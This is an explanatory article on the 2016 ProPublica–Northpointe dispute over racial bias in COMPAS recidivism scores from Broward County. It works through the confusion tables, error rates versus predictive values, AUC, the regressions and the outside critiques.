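# The 2016 dispute between Northpointe and ProPublica over racial bias in COMPAS risk scores

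## The score, the Florida data and the two parties

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that US courts, jails and probation departments use to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. In May 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, analysed COMPAS scores from one Florida county and reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, reanalysed the same data and replied in July 2016 that the scores were equally accurate and predictive for Black and white defendants. The dispute is more about which rates a fair score should equalise than about the counts used to compute them. The legal scholar Hamilton (2019), in *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that observers credit the dispute with starting a wider movement for fairness in algorithms.

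### COMPAS and its inputs

The Wisconsin Supreme Court described the two parts of a COMPAS report in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a case about the use of the score at sentencing. The risk assessment predicts recidivism, and the needs assessment identifies problems that a programme might address, such as unemployment, housing or substance abuse. Both use information from the person's criminal file and an interview.

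In Broward County, Florida, where ProPublica got its data, every defendant assessed before trial received at least three risk scores: general recidivism, violent recidivism and failure to appear in court. ProPublica analysed the first two, and the best-known numbers in the dispute come from the general score. Each score runs from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 Low, 5 to 7 Medium and 8 to 10 High. The scores are deciles that rank a person within a comparison group, so a score of 7 does not mean a 70 per cent chance of rearrest. The Wisconsin court also said that COMPAS compares a defendant with a group of similar people and does not give the likelihood that that defendant will reoffend.

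The full questionnaire has 137 items, some of which defendants answer and some of which come from criminal records. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article that began the dispute, quoted items on whether a parent ever went to jail or prison, how many of the person's friends take drugs illegally, and whether the person agrees that the hungry have a right to steal. No item on the questionnaire asks about race. Tim Brennan, who co-founded Northpointe, told the reporters that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that the score is less accurate without them.

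Most of these items have no effect on the risk scores, however. The company, by then trading as equivant, stressed this in 2018 after a study in the journal *Science Advances* described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* called that description a serious error, saying that the great majority of the 137 items are needs factors and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". But Northpointe's own report of July 2016 lists seven inputs to the general score and five to the violent score. The seven cover age, criminal record, drug problems, and schooling and work. The five cover age, past violence, past noncompliance, and schooling and work. Questions about hungry people and stealing belong to the needs side of the assessment.

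Northpointe treats the weights it gives the inputs as a trade secret. The day before the article came out, it gave ProPublica the basics of the formula but not the specific calculations. ProPublica therefore could not inspect the calculations and instead tested the score by comparing the scores people received with what happened to them afterwards.

### The Broward County data

Broward County adopted COMPAS in 2008, when its jails were crowded and overseen by a court-appointed monitor. The sheriff's office decided to score arrestees instead of building another jail, hoping to find people safe enough to release before trial. Nearly everyone arrested in the county has since received a score soon after booking, except people charged with murder and other capital crimes, who cannot get pretrial release. Judges see the scores when they decide whom to release. The county does not use them in sentencing,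 so a wrong label can lead to a defendant having to post bail or stay in jail before trial.

It is unclear how often high scores led judges to deny defendants pretrial release. John Hurley, the judge who oversaw most of the release hearings, told Angwin and colleagues that he had not relied on COMPAS in a couple of years. Defendants with higher scores were detained slightly longer before trial, but the reporters pointed out that they may also be poorer and less able to pay a bond. The Broward data are weak evidence of how judges used the scores, though they are good evidence of how well the scores forecast rearrest.

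ProPublica chose the county because it is large, uses COMPAS before trial and is in a state with strong open-records laws. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They dropped assessments made at parole, probation or other stages, which left 11,757 people scored before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, covering the period up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first and last name and date of birth. They used the sheriff's office's racial classifications.

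Matching by name produces errors when a clerk has mistyped a name or birth date. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found an error rate of 3.75 per cent, plus or minus 1.8 points. That rate is too low to explain the disputed gaps between groups, which are around twenty points.

Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the general score as a prediction of a new misdemeanour or felony offence within two years of the assessment, and ProPublica used the same window to define recidivism. It counted offences that led to a jail booking and came after the offence for which the person had been scored. It left out traffic tickets, some violations of municipal ordinances, arrests for missing a court date, and later charges for earlier crimes. Minor offences, such as the article's example of driving with an expired licence, counted the same as serious ones.

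The data record arrests and charges. Some people commit crimes and are never caught, and others are arrested for things they did not do. Both sides sometimes wrote of defendants who did or did not "reoffend", although neither could observe whether they had.

### The counts and the rates

ProPublica removed everyone for whom it had less than two years of information, which left 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white people. It then classed scores of 5 or above, which Northpointe labeled Medium or High, as "higher risk", citing a remark in Northpointe's guide that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. The dispute is based on the tables produced by sorting each group by label and outcome.

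**Black defendants**

| | Low (1–4) | Higher risk (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Rearrested | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| Total | 1,522 | 2,174 | 3,696 |

**White defendants**

| | Low (1–4) | Higher risk (5–10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| Rearrested | 461 | 505 | 966 |
| Total | 1,600 | 854 | 2,454 |

Each table gives five quantities. The base rate is the share of everyone in the group who had a new arrest. The false positive rate is the share labelled higher risk among people who had no new arrest. The false negative rate is the share labelled low risk among people who did have one. The positive predictive value is the share with a new arrest among people labelled higher risk, and the negative predictive value is the share without one among people labelled low risk.

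| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901 ÷ 3,696 = 51% | 966 ÷ 2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate | 805 ÷ 1,795 = 45% | 349 ÷ 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532 ÷ 1,901 = 28% | 461 ÷ 966 = 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 ÷ 2,174 = 63% | 505 ÷ 854 = 59% |
| Negative predictive value | 990 ÷ 1,522 = 65% | 1,139 ÷ 1,600 = 71% |

The false positive and false negative rates are calculated along the rows of the tables of counts. Each is the share of defendants with a given outcome who received the wrong label. The predictive values are calculated down the columns, as the share of defendants with a given label whose outcome matched it. ProPublica based its charge of bias on the error rates, and Northpointe based its defence on the predictive values. When base rates differ between groups, as they do here, an imperfect score cannot equalise all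 four rates.

The two directions are easy to confuse, and ProPublica did so in a reply to Northpointe that July. Its figures were correct, but it applied them to the wrong group. It described 1,488 white defendants as categorised as higher risk, when that was the number of white defendants with no new arrest, only 349 of whom had the higher-risk label. It also said that 45 per cent of Black higher-risk defendants were misclassified, against 23 per cent of white ones. Those are the false positive rates, which measure how many of the defendants with no new arrest were labelled higher risk. Among defendants who had the higher-risk label, the order is reversed, with 37 per cent of Black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 41 per cent of white defendants (349 of 854) having no new arrest.

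ProPublica reported that the score correctly predicted recidivism 61 per cent of the time. This figure is the positive predictive value for all 7,214 defendants together, meaning the share of those labelled higher risk who reoffended. About 65 per cent of all labels, low and higher risk combined, were correct.

The violent score has its own tables, which use a slightly smaller sample and the FBI's definition of violent crime. The score's positive predictive value was only 20 per cent, partly because arrests for violent offences were much rarer.

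### The exchange of 2016

ProPublica published "Machine Bias" on 23 May 2016, along with its methodology and the data for download. The article presented individual cases alongside the statistics. In one pair of cases, COMPAS rated Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old, high risk after she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter, while Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery, was rated low risk after he shoplifted tools. Two years later Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. Northpointe had already objected by letter, and the article quoted its statement that it did not accept the results or the claims based on them.

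The full answer came on 8 July, when William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, writing for the company's research department, published a 37-page report, *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*. The report's introduction on the company's website, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, rejects the finding of racial bias outright and attributes it to statistical errors, the first being the choice of measures that ignored the difference in base rates.

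On 13 July the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in the Loomis case that judges may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing if it is not the deciding factor. The court also required presentence reports that contain a score to carry warnings, including one that some studies had raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.

ProPublica replied to Northpointe in late July with two pieces and stood by its findings in both. One, written for general readers, argued that a score can look fair to the judge who uses it but unfair to a defendant whose risk it gets wrong. The other, *Technical Response to Northpointe*, addressed the company's statistical objections one at a time, conceding a few small points and rejecting the rest.

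### The company

Brennan, then a professor of statistics at the University of Colorado, founded Northpointe in 1989 with Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Traverse City, Michigan, and had built a system for classifying the prisoners in his jail. COMPAS followed in 1998, according to equivant. Brennan wanted it to improve on the Level of Service Inventory, a leading Canadian risk score, and to cover the major theories of why people commit crimes. He had not designed it for sentencing. In a Wisconsin appeal, he testified that he had at first wanted to stay away from the courts. He had gradually softened, he said, but still disliked the idea of a decision based on COMPAS alone. In 2011 he and Wells sold the company to Constellation Software, a conglomerate based in Toronto. Brennan co-created the score and also helped write the report that defended it.

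On 9 January 2017 Northpointe and two other Constellation companies, CourtView Justice Solutions and Constellation Justice Systems, took the shared name equivant, spelled with a lowercase e. The Court Technology Bulletin's *Some Big Court Technology Corporate News* (2017) reprinted their press release. In it Jeffrey Harmon, equivant's general manager, said that the three had been sister companies since 2011 and often dealt with the same agencies, which sometimes confused customers and fragmented the service. All existing products would continue. The release contains no mention of the dispute over COMPAS.

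The Northpointe name is still in use. The equivant website files the company's answer to ProPublica under "The Northpointe Suite". By early 2026, equivant's *Meet our team of experts* listed three software companies in the group: equivant Courts, also known as Courtview; equivant SCP, also known as Northpointe, which handles supervision, corrections and pretrial services; and ACT Innovations, which makes software for drug courts and testing laboratories. Constellation Software remains the parent. The Judicial Council of California's *Standard Amendment Coversheet*, signed in October 2025, extends an agreement for pretrial and case-management software until 31 October 2028 and names the contractor as "Northpointe Inc. d/b/a equivant" (doing business as equivant).

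## Northpointe's case from predictive values and ranking accuracy

In its July 2016 report, Northpointe argued that Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS risk label had about the same chance of rearrest, which it called predictive parity. It also argued that the score ranked people by risk equally well within each group, which it called accuracy equity. ProPublica had already published similar figures on both points in its May methodology, so the two sides disagreed mainly about how to interpret them.

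### Predictive parity

Northpointe divided the mistakes in the tables of counts into "Model Errors" and "Target Population Errors". Model Errors are the false positive and false negative rates. Target Population Errors are the complements of the predictive values: the share of people labelled higher risk who had no new arrest, and the share of people labelled low risk who did. Northpointe held that only the Target Population Errors could show bias, because they take account of each group's base rate and because a practitioner knows a defendant's label but not the outcome. Hamilton found neither term in the company's earlier public documents on COMPAS, and concludes that Northpointe invented them and presented them as established. The quantities themselves are standard in statistics, so the choice of which ones to use when testing for bias matters more than their names.

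The likelihood ratio of the higher-risk label is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Multiplying a group's odds of rearrest by this ratio gives the odds for members labelled higher risk. For Black defendants, the odds were 1,901 to 1,795, or 1.06, and the likelihood ratio was 1.61, which gives odds of 1.70 and a positive predictive value of 63 per cent. For white defendants, odds of 0.65 and a ratio of 2.23 give odds of 1.45 and a predictive value of 59 per cent. The label was therefore more informative about white defendants, but the higher Black base rate made up for the difference. If the likelihood ratio for Black defendants had been as high as for white defendants, their predictive value would have been 70 per cent.

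ProPublica misread these ratios in its technical response to Northpointe. It wrote that, because the likelihood ratio was lower for Black defendants, a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its own data, 59 per cent of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63 per cent of Black defendants with higher scores. A likelihood ratio measures how far a label should move an estimate of risk, and the final estimate also depends on the base rate. ProPublica's companion piece for general readers correctly reported that about 60 per cent of people classed as higher risk reoffended in both groups.

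### ProPublica's row labels

Northpointe also accused ProPublica of presenting Model Errors as if they were Target Population Errors. A table in "Machine Bias" gave false positive rates in a row headed "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend". Many readers would take these rates as the share of people labelled higher risk who did not reoffend. Northpointe printed a corrected table that gave that share.

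| Row | ProPublica: Black | ProPublica: white | Northpointe: Black | Northpointe: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, not rearrested | 44.9% | 23.5% | 37% | 41% |
| Labelled lower risk, rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% | 35% | 29% |

The order of the groups reverses in both rows.

ProPublica denied the charge, replying that Northpointe was describing predictive values, while ProPublica's own figures were true and false positive rates. This reply described the figures accurately but did not defend the row labels, which combine a prediction with an outcome and omit the group that each percentage is a share of. A reader could take the first row as a share of all defendants, but that share would be 22 per cent for Black defendants and 14 per cent for white defendants. The caption under the table had the same fault. It described Black people as almost twice as likely to be labelled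 higher risk but not reoffend, which is true only among people who did not reoffend. ProPublica had worded the comparison correctly in its methodology.

Northpointe was therefore right about the table's wording, but ProPublica's analysis did not contain the error. ProPublica made the same mix-up about the 1,488 white defendants in its July reply.

### How close the predictive values are

Northpointe tested parity by dividing the predictive value for white defendants by the value for Black defendants, so a ratio of 1 would mean equality. The ratio was 1.09 for negative predictive values (95 per cent confidence interval 1.04 to 1.15) and 0.939 for positive predictive values (0.880 to 1.00). By Northpointe's own calculation, the low-risk label did not have equal predictive value in the two groups, and equality for the higher-risk label was only just compatible with the data.

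Hamilton criticised Northpointe for not reporting whether the differences were statistically significant, although its confidence intervals give much the same information. She tested 5,278 Black and white defendants whom the county had scored within thirty days of arrest and found both differences significant, with p below 0.01 for positive predictive values and below 0.0001 for negative predictive values. The same test on ProPublica's larger sample gives a p-value of about 0.05 for positive predictive values. The evidence is stronger in Hamilton's smaller sample because the gap there is wider, so the result for the higher-risk label depends partly on which defendants an analyst includes.

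Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, applied a new statistical method to the same data. They estimated with 95 per cent confidence that the positive predictive value was 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and concluded that parity fails. Their interval is probably too narrow. They give 2,174 as the number of Black and white defendants labelled higher risk, but that figure counts only Black defendants; adding the 854 white defendants makes 3,028. The width of the interval fits the sampling error in the Black predictive value only, as if the white value were known exactly. When error in both values is included, ProPublica's counts give an interval from just below zero to 7.7 points.

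Tang and colleagues also broke the result down by age and sex. Black men under 45 labelled higher-risk were rearrested more often than white defendants with that label, while Black women were rearrested less often. The finding about Black women may reflect sex as much as race, because the white comparison group included both sexes and women with high scores were generally rearrested less often than men with high scores. ProPublica estimated that 47.5 per cent of women rated High had a new arrest within two years, against 61.2 per cent of men. Northpointe sold a separate version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

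Overall, 63 per cent of Black defendants labelled higher risk were rearrested, against 59 per cent of white defendants with that label. Among those labelled low risk, the rates were 35 and 29 per cent. If COMPAS had exaggerated the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants with the same label, Black defendants would have been rearrested less often. Hamilton nevertheless treats the lower negative predictive value for Black defendants as a disparate impact on them. That is hard to accept, since the lower value means that a larger share of the Black defendants who received the favourable label were later rearrested. She also found in her own regressions that the score slightly underpredicted rearrest for Black defendants.

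Part of the gap probably arises because the labels cover wide ranges of scores. In Hamilton's sample, 58 per cent of Black defendants and 33 per cent of white defendants scored 5 or above, which counts as higher risk, while 27 and 11 per cent scored 8 or above, which is the High band. Nearly half of the Black defendants labelled higher risk were thus in the High band, compared with a third of the white defendants, so one would expect the Black defendants with that label to be rearrested more often.

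The differences of four and six points in the predictive values are much smaller than the gaps of about twenty points in the error rates. Northpointe had good reason to call the predictive values similar, but not to call them equal for the low-risk label.

### Accuracy equity

Northpointe measured ranking accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut point. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest scored higher than a randomly chosen person without one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. Northpointe reported 0.692 for Black defendants and 0.693 for white defendants, with a p-value of 0.924 for the difference.

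ProPublica had found much the same thing in May using the concordance index, or c-index, a related measure that also accounts for how long people went before a new arrest. It reported 62.3 per cent for Black defendants and 62.5 per cent for white defendants. Neither side found that the score ranked people especially well. ProPublica quoted a rule of thumb from one of Northpointe's studies that an AUC of 0.70 or more is satisfactory and 0.60 to 0.70 shows low to moderate accuracy.

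Equal AUCs do not rule out the disparity that ProPublica reported, because an AUC calculated for one group compares people only with others in that group. If every Black defendant's score rose by one point, on a scale with room for the increase, their order and AUC would stay the same, but more of those who were never rearrested would cross the cut point. Hamilton found that Black defendants in Broward County had higher mean scores than white defendants, both among people with no new arrest (4.22 and 2.94) and among people with a new arrest (6.24 and 4.72).

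ProPublica objected that Northpointe had smoothed its curves, although COMPAS scores take only ten whole-number values, and argued that this hid differences between the groups. It published unsmoothed curves in which the differences were visible. The objection to the drawings is reasonable, but ProPublica gave no areas under the curves that contradicted Northpointe's, and its own c-index figures were almost identical across groups. ProPublica's case did not depend on the curves differing, because even if both groups shared a single curve, a cut point of 5 could give Black defendants a false positive rate of 45 per cent and white defendants a rate of 23 per cent.

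The two sides also disagreed about what the c-index means. Northpointe said that ProPublica had wrongly defined it as "percent accuracy". ProPublica answered that its methodology never used that phrase, and that Northpointe's own validation study had called the index a measure of "predictive accuracy". Both statements can be true, but Angwin and colleagues were less careful in the news article, where they wrote that an earlier Northpointe study had found "an accuracy rate of 68 percent". The methodology correctly gives that figure as concordance. A c-index of 68 per cent means that the score put 68 per cent of comparable pairs of people in the right order, not that 68 per cent of people received the right label.

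Hamilton sees a contradiction in Northpointe's reliance on the AUC, which is calculated entirely from true and false positive rates. Northpointe had dismissed those rates as useless to practitioners when ProPublica cited them. The contradiction is only partial. The AUC combines the rates at every cut point into a measure of ranking, whereas the false positive rate at a cut point of 5 also depends on how high a group's scores are. An analyst can consistently use the AUC to judge ranking while rejecting the false positive rate at one cut point as a measure of bias. But Northpointe could not consistently reject false positive rates on the grounds that nobody knows the outcome at the time of the assessment, because the AUC also depends on sorting people by that outcome.

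Hamilton makes a similar charge about base rates. Northpointe said that false positive rates ignore base rates, then attributed the gap in false positive rates to different base rates. These two statements are compatible. The formula for the false positive rate does not contain the base rate, but a group with a higher rearrest rate tends to have higher scores overall, including among members who are not rearrested.

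The company's 2017 guide for practitioners gives her stronger evidence of inconsistency. There, equivant cited similar false positive and true positive rates across groups in a California county as "evidence of model error fairness". The company accepted this comparison where COMPAS did well, after calling it a mistake in Broward County.

### The cut point

Northpointe argued that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by combining the Medium and High bands. A cut point of 5 does produce more false positives than a cut point of 8. But ProPublica had already tried the higher cut point in May and found that, among defendants with no new arrest, 16 per cent of Black defendants and 5 per cent of white defendants were rated High. Northpointe's tables show the same rates.

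ProPublica called the disparity "starker" at the higher cut point. The ratio does rise, from about two to one to about three to one, although the difference falls from 21 percentage points to 11. Northpointe was right that the choice of cut point affects how many people are wrongly labeled higher risk, but that choice does not account for the racial disparity.

A higher cut point also misses more people who are later rearrested. In Hamilton's sample, a cut point of 5 produced 1.4 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and 0.7 among white defendants. A cut point of 8 produced 4.8 false negatives for every false positive among Black defendants and 10.8 among white defendants.

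Northpointe also questioned the cut point, saying that defendants scored against different comparison groups, or norm sets, might not be comparable. ProPublica replied that it had used the Low, Medium and High labels that Northpointe's software gave each person. That is a sound answer for a study of the labels' effects, since judges in Broward County saw those labels regardless of which norm set was used.

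### The violent score

The violent recidivism score also has similar predictive values and unequal error rates. This comparison uses ProPublica's counts and again classes scores of 5 or above as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 443 ÷ 3,178 = 14% | 206 ÷ 2,265 = 9% |
| Positive predictive value | 273 ÷ 1,316 = 21% | 77 ÷ 457 = 17% |
| Negative predictive value | 1,692 ÷ 1,862 = 91% | 1,679 ÷ 1,808 = 93% |
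| False positive rate | 1,043 ÷ 2,735 = 38% | 380 ÷ 2,059 = 18% |
| False negative rate | 170 ÷ 443 = 38% | 129 ÷ 206 = 63% |

Across all racial groups, 20 per cent of people labelled higher risk were later arrested for a violent offence, compared with 11 per cent of all defendants. Angwin and colleagues called the score "remarkably unreliable" on this evidence. The label was wrong for about four in five people, but it had some predictive value, since those who received it were nearly twice as likely to be arrested for violence as defendants in general.

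Ranking accuracy does not reveal a low positive predictive value. ProPublica reported a c-index of 65.1 per cent for the violent score, slightly above the 63.6 per cent it found for the general score's three risk bands. But the violent score's positive predictive value was about a third of the general score's, mainly because violent rearrests are much rarer.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates that for a label to be right at least half the time, its likelihood ratio must be at least (1 − π) ÷ π, where π is the base rate. At Broward County's 11 per cent, the required ratio is nearly 8, and ProPublica's counts give 1.9. Many places have much lower rates of violent rearrest before trial, typically 2 to 5 per cent by Pollanen's account. At 3 per cent the required ratio is 32, while published studies suggest that current tools reach about 2 to 6. Rescaling the scores without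 changing the order of people cannot close the gap, because it leaves the likelihood ratio at each cut point unchanged.

Pollanen's estimate for COMPAS is more favourable than ProPublica's. It uses 4,743 people from the Broward data, with a 17.3 per cent base rate of violent rearrest, and a stricter cutoff that flagged only 9 per cent of people without a violent rearrest. The likelihood ratio was 4.3 and the positive predictive value 47 per cent. If that ratio held elsewhere, the predictive value would fall to 18 per cent at a base rate of 5 per cent and to 12 per cent at 3 per cent. Pollanen calculates that at the 3 per cent rate, a court would have to detain eight or nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence.

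## The dispute over regressions and data

Error rates and predictive values do not account for other differences between defendants, such as age and criminal record. ProPublica used regressions to adjust for some of these differences, and Northpointe objected to how it did so. ProPublica's main regression predicted a defendant's score from race, later rearrest and other facts. The usual regression for testing a risk score instead predicts rearrest from the score and race. In Broward County, the two regressions suggested opposite conclusions about the same defendants.

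### Where the 45 per cent comes from

ProPublica used logistic regression to estimate how each of several factors changed the odds of scoring 5 or above. The factors were race, sex, age group, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and whether the person had a new arrest within two years. Across 6,172 people, the coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477. A logistic coefficient is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio, so Black defendants' odds of scoring 5 or above were 1.61 times those of white defendants, other factors being equal.

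The published finding was that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score. This is a ratio of probabilities, or relative risk, and it depends on the baseline probability p₀ as well as the odds ratio:

relative risk = odds ratio ÷ (1 − p₀ + p₀ × odds ratio)

ProPublica's baseline was a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no new arrest. The regression gives him a 17.9 per cent chance of a higher score and a Black man with the same characteristics a 25.9 per cent chance, a relative risk of 1.45.

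| | General score | Violent score |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for Black defendants | 0.477 | 0.659 |
| Odds ratio | 1.61 | 1.93 |
| Chance of a higher score, white baseline | 17.9% | 9.6% |
| Chance of a higher score, Black equivalent | 25.9% | 17.0% |
| Relative risk | 1.45 | 1.77 |
| Relative risk if the baseline were 50% | 1.23 | 1.32 |

The violent score's 77 per cent comes from the same calculation, applied to a regression on 4,020 people.

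ProPublica published the notebook and data behind the story in a public repository, *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*. D-Lab's *Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)*, a teaching resource from the University of California, Berkeley, reruns the general-score regression and applies this formula, giving a coefficient of 0.4772 and a relative risk of 1.4528. The formula also reproduces other figures that ProPublica published, such as women being 19.4 per cent more likely than men to get a higher score.

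Northpointe said that ProPublica had miscalculated and misinterpreted the relative risks. ProPublica's calculation is correct for the baseline defendant, but it described the result as if it applied to Black defendants in general. In the same regression, a white man under 25 with a felony charge, two prior offences and no new arrest has a 58 per cent chance of a higher score, and a Black man with the same characteristics has a 69 per cent chance. The Black defendant is therefore 19 per cent more likely to get a higher score, although the gap of 11 percentage points is wider than the baseline gap of 8. The odds ratio of 1.61 is a better summary because it is the same for every defendant in the model.

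### Regression in two directions

Northpointe mainly objected that ProPublica had run a "reverse" regression, which holds rearrest constant. Rearrest is an imperfect measure of a person's risk, and a reverse regression can contradict one that predicts rearrest.

A made-up example shows how. Suppose that a low score always means a 30 per cent chance of rearrest and a high score always means 60 per cent, whatever a person's group. Group A has 60 people with high scores and 40 with low scores, and Group B has the reverse. The expected outcomes are:

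| | Group A: low | Group A: high | Group B: low | Group B: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested | 28 | 24 | 42 | 16 |
| Rearrested | 12 | 36 | 18 | 24 |

Among people with no new arrest, 46 per cent of Group A have high scores, compared with 28 per cent of Group B. The odds of a high score are 2.25 times as great in Group A, both among these people and among those with a new arrest. A reverse regression would therefore show a large group difference "controlling for recidivism", even though every score is exactly right. Rearrest depends partly on chance, so people with the same outcome can differ in risk. A group with more high-risk people will have more of them both among those who are rearrested and among those who are not.

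The Broward counts follow this pattern. Before any adjustment, Black defendants' odds of a higher-risk label were 2.68 times those of white defendants. The ratio was 2.65 among people with no new arrest and 2.35 among people with one, so holding rearrest constant hardly narrows the gap. ProPublica had answered the charge that it ignored base rates by saying that its logistic regression accounted for the difference in recidivism, and these figures weaken that reply. Most of the fall to 1.61 in the regression comes from the other factors, such as age and prior offences.

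In the other direction, the same counts show that Black defendants labelled low risk had 1.33 times the odds of rearrest of white defendants with that label. Among those labelled higher risk, the ratio was 1.18. Black defendants were more likely to be labelled higher risk than white defendants with the same outcome, which on its own might suggest that the score was too harsh on them. But they were also more likely to be rearrested than white defendants with the same label, which suggests that it was slightly too lenient.

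ProPublica answered that its logistic model "wasn't trying to predict who would recidivate". ProPublica had wanted to know whether race was related to getting a high score once other factors were held constant. That is a reasonable question, but the answer is hard to interpret because COMPAS does not use race as an input. If ProPublica had included every input exactly as the software used it, the coefficient for race would have been zero. But it had no data on drug problems, schooling or work, and it put ages into three bands, so that a 26-year-old counted the same as a 44-year-old. The race coefficient of 0.477 therefore reflects differences between Black and white defendants in whatever the regression left out or measured coarsely.

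The regression can therefore show that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants who were similar on the factors ProPublica had data on, but not whether a higher chance of rearrest justified those scores. Testing that requires a forward regression, which treats rearrest as an accurate measure of crime. A forward regression also can't settle whether it is right to hold someone's schooling or unemployment against them at a bail hearing.

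### The survival model

ProPublica also ran a forward analysis, which both sides cited. It used a Cox model to compare groups by their hazard, the rate of new arrests at a given time among people who have not yet had one. ProPublica followed each person from the day of the score until a new offence or 1 April 2016, leaving out time in custody. People rated High had 3.5 times the hazard of people rated Low, compared with 5.6 times in an earlier Northpointe study.

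ProPublica then let the effect of the label differ by race. Its coefficients give the following hazards, measured against white defendants rated Low:

| Label | White defendants | Black defendants | Black ÷ white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Medium | 2.32 | 2.58 | 1.11 |
| High | 3.61 | 3.95 | 1.09 |

ProPublica compared risk labels within each race and concluded that the score performed differently across racial groups. White defendants rated High had 3.61 times the hazard of white defendants rated Low, while the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99 (3.95 ÷ 1.32). Northpointe compared the races within each label and pointed out that Black defendants had the higher hazard at every level.

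Both readings of the table are correct. The labels distinguished less sharply among Black defendants, mainly because Black defendants rated Low were rearrested more often than white defendants rated Low. That is a weakness in the score, but it does not mean a High rating exaggerated the risk of Black defendants. The difference between 3.61 and 2.99 is also uncertain, with a p-value of 0.057. The standard error that ProPublica published implies that the ratio for Black defendants was between 68 and 101 per cent of the ratio for white defendants. ProPublica found no such significant difference for the violent score.

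The likelihood ratios that ProPublica misread have a similar pattern. The higher-risk label was less informative about Black defendants, but those who received it were still rearrested more often than white defendants with the same label. The low-risk label was more informative about Black defendants, multiplying their odds of rearrest by 0.51, compared with 0.62 for white defendants.

ProPublica also made an argument that does not depend on likelihood ratios. It said that after it corrected for age, sex and prior crimes, Black defendants with higher scores were less risky than comparable white defendants. This can be true even though Black defendants had the higher hazard at every label. If Black defendants with a given label tended to have longer records, and the score gave too little weight to records, adjusting for records could reverse the comparison. The result would matter to a judge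 who looks at the record and the score together. It would be evidence that COMPAS weighs its inputs badly, but it would not change how often people with each label were rearrested.

### Tests by outside researchers

In September 2016, the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published their own test, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, in the journal *Federal Probation*. They argued that ProPublica had mistaken a difference in average scores for bias. They said that professional standards for educational and psychological tests already define how to look for bias, and that ProPublica had not applied them. Under this approach, a researcher checks whether the score predicts the outcome equally strongly in each group, and whether people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome regardless of group.

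Flores and colleagues compared AUCs for Black and white defendants, then predicted rearrest from the score, race and the interaction between them. They used 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. The rearrest rates for each label were close:

| Label | White defendants rearrested | Black defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

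They concluded that ProPublica's analysis was misguided and its conclusions faulty. The odds ratios between the races are about 1.3, 1.1 and 1.1, nearly the same as the hazard ratios in ProPublica's Cox model. The disagreement was again about what counts as bias.

Flores and colleagues also criticised ProPublica for relying on an interaction with a p-value of 0.0578. They argued that a sample of more than 10,000 people needed a threshold nearer 0.001. They also suggested reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals, which was better advice. They had a stake in the wider argument, since Lowenkamp, a co-author, worked for the office that administers the federal courts and had co-written a study defending the courts' own risk tool. But they said they were not advocating for COMPAS and did not endorse risk assessment at sentencing.

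ProPublica's Julia Angwin answered with a marked-up copy of the paper, *Pro Publica comments on "False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses"*, which a Harvard-hosted casebook lists as Angwin (2019). Her colleague Jeff Larson had defended ProPublica's approach a month before the paper came out, in comments on an analysis posted online by abegong (2016). Larson argued that agencies act on a threshold, so what matters is who falls on the wrong side of it. He concluded from the higher false positive rate that the score "over predicts" Black defendants' risk. That does not follow. As the made-up example shows, a score can be exactly right in both groups and still produce unequal false positive rates. abegong asked whether ProPublica meant that the score was statistically biased or that it was unfair in some other way. Larson replied that abegong should look more closely at the published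 articles.

Hamilton was more critical of Northpointe than Flores and colleagues were, but her forward regressions showed slight underprediction for Black defendants, in the same direction as the rearrest rates they reported. Both studies used samples of the same size from the same files, so they do not confirm each other as a study of a second county would.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston 2026) proposes a newer method, which tests whether a score predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts something impermissible, such as race. The test recalibrates the score to each outcome and then compares the prediction errors. When Coston applied it to an admissions setting, it could not establish that the algorithm predicted the intended outcome better than it predicted race. The paper uses a criminal justice example mainly to illustrate the method's limits.

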